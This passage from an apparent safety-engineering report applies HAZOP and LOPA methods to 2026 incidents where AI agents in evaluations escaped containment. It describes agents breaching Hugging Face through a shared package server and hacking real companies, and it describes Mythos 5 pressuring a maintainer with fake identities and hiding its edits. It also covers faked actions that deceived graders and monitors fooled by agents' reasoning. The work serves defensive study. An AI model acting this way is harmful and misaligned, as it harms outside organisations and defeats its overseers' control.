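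By June, OpenAI had evidence that agents left notes and shared techniques, and it had trained this model to collaborate. A team could therefore have expected agents to help each other, but it would probably still have assumed that each agent was trying to complete its own task. Nothing in the earlier events suggested that hundreds of agents would work on joint projects to their own detriment.

However, the team could have prevented this without predicting it. If they had predicted only that agents might exchange a hint through a shared package server, they would have had reason to give each run its own server, which would also have stopped agents from using the server to organise a campaign.

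Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but some of their findings are more certain than others. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, so the figures for the scale of the incident are probably about right.

The conclusions about motives are less certain. The investigators could not read most of the material themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the grader. The investigators could not run the main research model, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report.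 They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

### Eleven days to an alert that stopped the runs

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process ended the agents' runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

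On 19 July, eleven and a half days after agents regained access to the internet, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package server. The alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Some of the agents in that attack ran on a different research model and had regained administrator rights with keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two incidents were related.

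Even on 19 July, the response was slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin to stop the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from where OpenAI stored them, and took full control of a machine that hosted the package server. "Monitor: late" is an ordinary entry on a HAZOP worksheet, and OpenAI could have learned from a rehearsal how long a shutdown takes.

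OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after the incident, having used the lessons to make its monitoring better at detecting this behaviour in reviews of past runs, so the monitor it had in early July might have done worse. An earlier alert would have been useless if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

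### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules address that problem. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody had established that it was dangerous enough to stop. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

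OpenAI also changed the barriers. Risky code must run inside stronger sandboxes based on virtual machines, with two separate layers of network isolation. High-risk runs must not access the internet, even through another service, but they may use a store of saved pages when a specific task requires it. OpenAI is using its own models to search for weaknesses before other agents find them. This should reduce the number of unknown flaws but cannot show that none are left. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

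OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This could make future agents less likely to look for ways to escape. A HAZOP team should still assume that the training has failed, because an evaluation has to test, among other things, whether it worked.

In August, many of these measures were still in progress. OpenAI had promised clearer rules about who can approve a restart and had made each restart subject to review, but it had not described what the reviewer must check. If the reviewer knows only about the latest break-in, as the leaders did on 5 July, formal approval would add little.

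### Hindsight and the California lawsuit

One objection to this analysis is that it relies on hindsight. People who know how an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Even a small HAZOP produces dozens of entries, and nobody knows which deserved the most attention until afterwards.

The best protection against this is to use only evidence that existed before the decision. The table uses only such evidence for the restart on 7 July.

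| Hazard | Evidence before the restart | Could a team have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can write to a shared server | Agents had written files there since 20 April | Yes |
| The server gives agents a route to the internet | Agents had used it this way since 26 May | Yes |
| Agents with impossible tasks go out of bounds | The training run on 8 May; 198 tasks that no model had solved | Yes |
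| Many agents make a rare discovery likely, then share it | The size of the planned runs; techniques shared on the board in June | Yes |
| The server has another unknown flaw | Agents had already exploited two | As a class, but not the particular flaw |
| Hundreds of agents work on joint projects | Notes between agents; training in collaboration | Small-scale help, but probably not this |

Some of this evidence was in logs that perhaps nobody had read at the time, so a team would have had to look for it. But OpenAI staff had seen both the message board and the internet access by the end of May.

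The objection applies more to the first review than to the restart. Before April, a sensible team might have found "agents leave each other notes on the package server" far-fetched, and might have given it a low priority even if they had written it down. By 7 July it had happened, staff had reported it, and agents had taken over the server. OpenAI largely accepts this. It wrote in its August statement that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, though in its technical report it wrote only that they "could have".

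On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It alleges more than 80 escapes in total (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

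Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This reply may partly help the state, because if the laboratories had identified the challenge before July, OpenAI had reason to plan for it.

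On 7 July, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents would get out through the package server again and use other people's accounts. "Entirely foreseeable" is much closer to the truth about that general danger than about how the attack happened, for which it is too strong. The particular flaws were unknown, and the agents' large joint projects would have surprised most reviewers. California and OpenAI also disagree about how the attack was detected. California writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In the account OpenAI published, its own alert on 19 July led it to contact Hugging Face about the stolen credentials.

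## Two evaluations with live internet access: Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in a package server before they could reach the internet. In July 2026, two other organisations discovered that their agents had attacked real targets without breaking out, because the test environments were already connected. Nobody at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had meant to leave the connection open, whereas testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had opened theirs on purpose. These are different problems for a HAZOP team, because Anthropic's connection was a departure from the design and UK AISI's was part of it.

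### Seven runs in Irregular's environments

Anthropic began to review its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face. It stopped all the evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs, and in six of them Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. When Anthropic published this account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

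All six runs took place in environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run evaluations for Anthropic. In each task, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target, and the prompt incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access.

In four of the runs, a model called Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real, but it carried on. In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one belonging to a security company, whose infrastructure the agent then entered. In the sixth, an internal research model could not reach its target, scanned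 about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The July review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts, the records of runs, for METR to examine. The review had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations and training runs. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts with such signs. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

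The July review began with a judgement about which runs could have reached the internet, and a mistake in the same kind of judgement had caused the incidents. The second scan looked for traces of actual connections, so it depended much less on beliefs about the environments. A team checking an environment before a run can likewise either read the configuration or try to connect to the internet.

In at least three of the four incidents, the agent had also hit an obstacle in its assigned task. Opus 4.7 and the research model had trouble reaching their targets, and the version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it failed to abort its task. The recommendation in the earlier worksheet's "no solution" row is to let an agent report that its task is impossible. The January run suggests that testers should also test the reporting method.

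### "More destinations"

The open connection is a very simple deviation for a HAZOP team to consider, and it falls under the "more destinations" row of the earlier worksheet. The team only has to ask how anyone knows that the agent can't reach the rest of the internet. A tester can check by trying to load a public website from inside the environment. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

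The team should test for internet access from every machine the agent is supposed to break into, as well as from the container where the agent starts, because a successful agent will be working from those machines. Anthropic says the fault left internet access open on the machines Claude reached during the exercise, so a test run only from the starting container might have passed.

Telling the agent in its prompt that there was no internet access did nothing to block traffic, though a team in a hurry might have listed it in the column for existing safeguards. Because the statement was wrong, it also gave the agent a reason to treat real companies as part of the test environment. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently when it encountered real systems if the prompt had said the connection existed.

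Since August, Anthropic has asked evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. An instruction is better because it still applies when the network rules fail. It can also greatly reduce bad behaviour, but it cannot block it, as an experiment at UK AISI illustrates.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run from the institute's July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a public software project. They edited the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in every sample. When they added a section headed "DO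 NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in three of 25 samples.

That is a fall from 100% to 12%, although with only 25 samples the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Testers would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might work better. Even so, a laboratory that runs a task hundreds of times can't rely on the instruction alone.

Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for a barrier, so a HAZOP team should not close a row because the model gave the right answer in an interview. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models this way, and six frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models.

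### Was Claude misled?

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. Claude had read in its prompt that it was in a simulation, and it acted accordingly. If that were the whole explanation, an accurate prompt would remove most of the problem.

Anthropic revised this view after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the results came from a real system. Making the evidence clearer did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that stopped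 may have done so by chance, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that its target was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attacks. Clear limits in the prompt would therefore probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

The dispute about motives doesn't affect the "more destinations" row, because closing the connection would have stopped all four incidents whatever the motives were. It does affect the safeguards column, where a team cannot list "the agent will notice that the target is real and stop" for any of these models.

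Anthropic tested whether one of its offline monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after a run, would have caught the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%.

This resembles the high-temperature alarm wired to the same faulty sensor as the cooling controls. The agent's mistaken account of its situation both led to the attack and made the monitor ineffective, so the two failures had a common cause. But reading an agent's reasoning can be very useful, as it probably would have been at OpenAI. A laboratory could use one monitor with access to the reasoning and another without it, and stop the run if either raises an alert.

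### The gap between two companies

Anthropic wrote the prompts, and Irregular owned the environment. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies but doesn't explain what each had assumed. Neither knew about the fault until the July review, although a run in January had used an open connection.

A HAZOP should be good at finding this kind of gap, because the person who states the design intention and the person who knows how the equipment is set up have to discuss the same line on the drawing. Here, those people worked for different companies, Anthropic and Irregular. A review by either company alone could easily have recorded "no internet access" as something the other had taken care of.

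In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones. A hazard analysis limited to the company's own computers leaves out a contractor's test environment, even though the company's most capable model is running there without its usual safeguards.

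Chemical companies face a similar problem when they hire another firm to make a product from their recipe. The customer knows the reaction and the contractor knows the reactor, so neither can do a complete hazard study without the other. For an evaluation, the developer should share what it knows about the model's behaviour, and the contractor should show how it has tested the network. Someone also needs the authority to stop the runs at both organisations.

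Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the environment must have no internet access, and the evaluator must verify this before each evaluation. The evaluator must also confirm that the task is solvable in principle, state which targets and actions are in scope, and run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the agent goes beyond them. Anthropic says it follows the same practices.

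The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the four incidents as one problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. It also reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. In October, Anthropic restricted internet access for its internal evaluations after models targeted government websites, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

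### A connection that UK AISI opened on purpose

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%).

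A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort. It searched the internet for words related to its task, found an unrelated open-source project and tried to get malicious code into it. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

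The maintainer and the member of the public who inspected the code acted as safeguards, but UK AISI could not have listed them on a worksheet because neither knew that a test was taking place.

The institute's virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. UK AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had no network sandboxing at all. Given that the safety filters were also off, Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising".

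A HAZOP might have missed this hazard, which is an example of Baybutt's problem of the dangerous intention. If the design intention for the network node is "provide internet access", an agent that contacts a stranger through the internet has not deviated from it.

The remedy is to write down what the access is for. If the intention is "let the agent download the tools it needs", the guide word "other than" leads the team to consider that an agent might use the connection for something else, such as sending messages, opening accounts or uploading files. The team would then have to ask what prevents each of these. UK AISI's agents had not even been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the institute's technical report, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law.

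An open internet connection also undoes other precautions. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. Giving each run its own results store would not have prevented this, because the agents could use a public website as shared storage.

The prompts were also faulty. In a number of runs, a configuration error led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. In HAZOP, this falls under the guide word "part of", because the agent received only some of what it needed. The error doesn't explain every case, since agents in some runs went out of bounds even with the correct instructions.

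UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which is fast compared with OpenAI. But it discovered the incident only on the fourth day, and partly by luck. The institute had no monitor built to watch the evaluation. Its general security tools raised an alert because an agent was sending data through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They might not have done so if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

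### The judgement that UK AISI did not revisit

UK AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Its decision to allow internet access stayed the same, unlike at Flixborough, where staff altered the plant without a proper review.

Plants handle this problem with a procedure called management of change, which would need some adaptation. OSHA's rule requires a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, any new instructions staff will need, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the same specification as the old one.

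Switching to a new AI model is like a plant receiving a more reactive chemical in the same kind of drum. The change can look like a replacement in kind because the tester edits only one name in a configuration file, and the containers, network rules and tasks stay as they were.

Tests of successive models show how misleading the old name can be. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task with no solution inside its stated scope and measured the share of runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action. The rate was 22% for Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 31% for Opus 5. It was 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary evaluation, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but they still show that a model can behave much worse or much better than the previous one.

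The results also depend on the hazard. In a different test, Anthropic measured how often models tried to escape a sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried, although it had acted harmfully in a third of the flag-capture runs. Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, more than any other model, although it had acted harmfully in only 27% of the flag-capture runs. A team therefore cannot close one row of a worksheet based on a reassuring result for another.

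Even two versions of one model may behave differently. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 both with and without some early exercises designed to teach it to respect boundaries. Staff found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. An outside tester who had reviewed the version trained with the exercises would have had little reason to expect the released one to behave differently, unless Anthropic had explained what changed.

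The table suggests which changes should trigger a review.

| Change | What it can invalidate | Review before the next run |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | Rows that the team closed because the action seemed too difficult or unlikely | Reopen those rows; begin with a few contained runs |
| More runs, longer runs or more computing power | The assumption that a rare event won't happen; the monitor's ability to keep up | Repeat the arithmetic; test the monitor at the new load |
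| New tool or network destination | The drawing | Study the new node and its connections to the others |
| Model safeguards switched off | Every row that lists them as protection | Do a full study, unless an earlier one already assumed they were off |
| New contractor or host | Knowledge of how the environment is set up | Hold a joint session; test every outside connection |
| Edited prompt or task | The assumption that the agent can finish within scope | Have someone else read the prompt and solve the task |
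| Serious incident at another laboratory | Judgements about what agents will do | Check within days whether the same kind of failure is possible |

UK AISI had reason to apply the last row. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations by 23 July, and the unsanctioned actions at UK AISI began on 25 July. Four days is a short time for a government institute to reconsider its methods, but UK AISI could have paused its runs with open internet access in that time.

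### How often the reviews would come

Since April 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI have reported tests of at least ten notable models from Anthropic and OpenAI: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and 5.1, Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Ten models in about eight months is roughly 15 a year. An institute that tests models from several developers would have more models to test.

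A small HAZOP takes up to 260 person-hours by the earlier estimate, so 15 of them would take up to 3,900, or about two people working full-time for a year. A large laboratory could staff that, but most of the time would go into re-examining parts of the environment that had not changed. If six people instead spent half a day on the rows that depend on the model, 15 reviews would take 360 person-hours. If the other changes in the table led to two more half-day sessions a month, the total would be about 940 person-hours a year, or half of one person's time. Full studies of new environments would be extra.

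UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months after the incident. A half-day meeting for each new model takes little time by comparison, but no one can know whether one would have prevented the incident. A team used to open internet access might well have approved it again.

An expiry date would help with this, but the five years OSHA allows plants is far too long for a judgement about what AI agents can do. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete UK AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two models had solved the institute's hardest cyber range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. A judgement based on a model's limits should probably expire after three months or when the next model arrives, whichever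 comes first.

### The reforms and plant practice

UK AISI announced on 1 October that it was ready to resume most evaluations, after work supported by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) covers changes to internet access, monitoring and the design of evaluations. The institute now uses two separate network blocks, a live monitor and automatic checks before a run. It also tests whether agents can escape, starting with weaker models.

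The two network blocks are like two layers of protection in an industrial plant, but a single fault could still defeat both, as happened with OpenAI's package server. UK AISI should check whether the blocks share an administrator account, a configuration file or a list of permitted addresses.

The automatic checks are comparable to a plant's pre-start-up safety review, but they are more consistent. A program repeats the same test before every run, while a person inspecting the same environment for the hundredth time may stop looking carefully. The checks cover only what someone thought to test, so they can't replace the HAZOP that decides what to check.

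Engineers often test a new vessel with water before filling it with anything dangerous, because a water leak does little harm. Starting escape tests with weaker models follows the same logic. Anthropic instead asks that the model due for evaluation first examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This test is more demanding because a stronger model may find a hole that a weaker one would miss, but it relies on the model to try hard and report what it finds. Laboratories could do both, beginning with the weaker model.

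Passing the test with a weaker model should count for little on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at UK AISI's hardest range, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Holding GPT-5.6 Sol would have been weak evidence that a sandbox could hold GPT-6 Astra, much as 110 batches in a one-litre reactor were weak evidence that T2's recipe was safe at full scale.

UK AISI's most important reform may be requiring testers to justify internet access, which they used to have by default. The institute already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations, but not in its cyber ranges. The new requirement is close to the plant rule that someone must authorise a change before it happens. It would be stronger if each approval covered a named model and ended on a fixed date.

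The Australian guidance of November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, assigns responsibility more clearly than either set of reforms. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests and manage their risks, such as chief information security officers. It treats monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure as parts of the testing system, along with the software that runs the agent. In plants, too, managers share responsibility for process safety with engineers, and the Texas City explosion showed the danger of managers leaving recommendations unfinished.

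The document's key actions have close equivalents in plants. Its shutdown tests, for example, are similar to emergency drills. Another key action, fixing vulnerabilities and learning from incidents and evaluations, covers part of management of change, but none specifies which changes require a new review before testing continues. The document is also guidance, whereas OSHA can fine an employer that changes a covered process without following the management of change procedure.

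UK AISI's December report on its hardest range describes another setup error, which gave the models more starting access than the testers had intended. On a HAZOP worksheet, this is "credentials: more access rights". The error made the result harder to interpret because the models did not have to gain all of their access to the simulated network for themselves. If the extra access had been to one of the institute's own systems, the same kind of error would have left a gap in containment. A pre-run check should compare everything an agent can log in to with a written list and block the run if the two differ.

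## Layers of protection analysis and the numbers it needs

UK AISI now puts two network blocks and a live monitor between an agent and the outside world. A HAZOP team can list all three on a worksheet, but it cannot tell from the list whether they are enough or how much the second block adds to the first. At a chemical plant, an analyst would use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) for this, multiplying a few rough numbers to estimate how often the accident would still happen.

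The formula is short:

Event frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × ...

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand, the chance that a layer does not work when the plant needs it.

Suppose the batch reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator should shut off the feed when the high-temperature alarm sounds, but fails to do so one time in ten. The relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The vessel then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. A company with 100 such reactors should expect a burst about once a century.

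If the company tolerates only 0.00001 bursts a year, it must cut the expected frequency by another factor of ten. It could install an automatic feed shut-off with a PFD of 0.1, or add a second cooling pump so that cooling fails less often. Analysts mostly work in powers of ten because the data are rarely precise enough for anything finer.

An accident usually has several possible causes, so in a real study the analyst does the calculation for each one and adds up the results. The analyst also multiplies by "conditional modifiers", such as the chance that a vapour cloud ignites or that somebody is standing nearby.

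### What counts as a layer

An analyst can include a safeguard in the formula only if it meets four criteria. It must be specific, able to stop the accident being analyzed by itself. It must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. It must be dependable, with evidence for the PFD the analyst claims. It must be auditable, so that someone can inspect and test it.

The bursting disk at T2 would have failed the specificity test because T2 had sized it for normal operation, not for a runaway reaction. The level transmitter at Texas City would have failed the last two tests because investigators found no record of any work on it in five years.

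The calculation depends most on the layers failing independently. If they do, two layers with a PFD of 0.01 each have a combined PFD of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If instead a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared fault, such as the loss of a common power supply, that fault disables both layers with a probability of 0.001. The separate failures add only 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008, so the combined PFD is about 0.001, ten times the figure for independent layers. A third layer with the same power supply would hardly help, because the shared fault would disable it too.

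HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a failure in a unit that recovers petrol vapour at fuel terminals. The unit's overfill prevention system depended on the ordinary control system, so when the control system failed, the overfill prevention failed too and petrol escaped.

Shared parts are easy to miss because they often sit at the end of the chain. *A discussion of some common pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) gives the example of two high-level alarms on a fuel tank, each with its own sensor. If both rely on the same valve to stop the flow, a stuck valve makes both useless. Both can also fail if they rely on the same operator to respond, who may already be busy watching the tank fill.

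### Fifteen studies after Buncefield

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. A task group of regulators and fuel companies then suggested layers of protection analysis (LOPA) as a consistent way to decide how reliable a depot's overfill protection had to be, and operators sent their LOPA studies to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these studies, seven in detail.

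The most common problem, found in all 15 analyses, was that analysts had copied failure rates from an international standard without showing that the rates suited the site. Many analyses did not show that their layers were independent, and often the same level gauge or controller appeared in more than one layer. None described how the initiating events were identified, and only one tested how much its conclusion depended on an uncertain input.

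The total frequency of initiating events ranged from 0.000235 to 11.8 a year, a factor of about 50,000. Some of that difference is real, because the sites received different amounts of fuel in different ways. But several analysts also split a single cause into steps and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent, which can make an ordinary mistake look almost impossible.

Using the wrong units also caused errors. One company entered 0.011 a year as the rate at which a valve fails to close, when 0.011 was the probability of failure per use. With a delivery every three days, or about 122 a year, the valve would fail about 1.3 times a year. An AI laboratory could easily make the same mistake by treating a rate per run as a rate per study.

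The study from "Company G" shows how much the rules matter. The company listed four initiating events whose frequencies added up to 0.95 a year. It claimed a factor of 0.2 for staff training and 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures, neither of which LOPA allows. It also claimed a PFD of 0.3 for the tank gauge's alarm, although failure of the gauge was one of the initiating events.

| Version of the calculation | Harmful fires a year | About once in |
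|---|---|---|
| As the company submitted it | 0.0019 | 520 years |
| Without credit for training and emergency procedures | 0.019 | 52 years |
| Also without credit for the gauge's alarm | 0.064 | 16 years |

The last row is too harsh, because the alarm would still work if the cause were something like a leaking valve. Chambers and colleagues also thought the company had overestimated how often the gauge fails. Even so, applying two of LOPA's rules changes the answer by a factor of about 33 with no new data. HSE does not endorse the companies' figures, and the reviewers accepted the site descriptions without checking them.

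These problems persisted after the guidance improved. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) included an appendix on LOPA for tank overfills, and site operators then submitted new studies. Chambers and Pearson report that regulators still found doubtful data and that the studies treated dependence inconsistently. Some studies claimed that a human operator errs only once in 1,000 times, a rate that HSE's specialists regard as very low without strong evidence. One engineer could not remember where the company's figures came from, only that it had always used them. Analysts had also taken ignition probabilities for petrol vapour from a report on blowouts at offshore platforms.

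### Seven teams at one ammonia store

The depots in the Buncefield studies differed, so the studies don't measure how much analysts would disagree about the same plant. An EU project, ASSURANCE, had tested this between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams assessed one ammonia store using the same documents, a joint site visit and a set of common assumptions. The teams did full risk analyses, which are more elaborate than LOPA but rely on the same kinds of failure rates.

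For 11 agreed accident scenarios, the highest frequency estimate was between 6 and 14,000 times the lowest, with a median ratio of 44. The largest disagreement was about the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, which would break or come loose once in about 480 years by one estimate and once in 6.7 million years by another.

Most of the reasons were mundane. The teams assumed different lengths for the same pipe, and some ignored that a pipe was in use for only part of the year. Some left out valves and flanges. Others took different numbers from the same data source. Lauridsen and colleagues also recall an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between teams, so an analyst who gives an error range may still be overconfident.

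The six teams that estimated frequencies agreed fairly well about which accidents were most and least likely. All six ranked a truck's tank bursting among the least likely. The seventh team, which counted how many barriers would have to fail instead of estimating frequencies, ranked it among the most likely. Few things have to go wrong for a truck's tank to burst, but each is very rare, and a count of barriers leaves that out.

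LOPA has a mixed record. Analysts can disagree by several orders of magnitude about how often an event will happen, even with a familiar chemical and decades of data on pipes and valves. They are better at ranking accidents, as long as they consider how strong each barrier is.

### Two incident rates, 1,900 times apart

To apply LOPA to an agent evaluation, an analyst would first need an initiating event frequency. Two published counts look usable. At UK AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. In Anthropic's first review, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or 0.004%. In a study of 10,000 runs, the analyst would expect about 820 runs with an incident at UK AISI's rate and 0.4 at Anthropic's.

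Chance explains very little of the gap between the two rates. If the runs were independent, the true rates would probably lie between about 4% and 15% for UK AISI and between 0.002% and 0.009% for Anthropic. The ranges are so far apart because the two organisations counted different things.

UK AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including failed ones, while Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into somebody's system. UK AISI also gave every agent an open internet connection. Anthropic describes its 141,006 runs as ones in which Claude could have obtained internet access, which does not establish how many had a working connection. UK AISI's runs all involved one kind of challenge, which was hard and had a faulty prompt in some runs, while Anthropic's review covered many evaluations.

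The incident rate also depends on the model. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with incidents at UK AISI, and the rate among the 79 runs with other models was 1.3%. A laboratory that applied the 8.2% rate to its own runs would be assuming the same mix of models that UK AISI used that week.

Even if the two organisations had counted in the same way, there would be another serious problem, because in LOPA the initiating event frequency has to describe what happens before the safeguards act. UK AISI's figure comes close to that for network controls, because its cyber ranges had no controls that kept agents off the wider internet. Anthropic's figure is a rate of completed break-ins, so it already reflects whatever stopped the agents in the other runs. An analyst who multiplied it by the PFD of a network block might count the same protection twice. Chambers and Pearson warn about this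 in records of human error, which already reflect the precautions in place when people made the errors.

A laboratory also can't treat its runs as independent events. One agent at UK AISI left accounts and files that later agents found and used. In OpenAI's evaluation, agents in separate sandboxes shared a message board, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that within four hours the agents had developed a universal way to cheat.

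A better source is a rehearsal with the same model, task and time limit, in a contained environment with a simulated internet. Staff count every attempt to leave, successful or not. The laboratory needs about 3,000 runs without an attempt to support a claim that fewer than one run in 1,000 includes one, by the arithmetic used earlier for T2's batches. It also has to assume that the agent behaves as it would with the real internet, which nobody can guarantee.

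### An agent looks for the next gap

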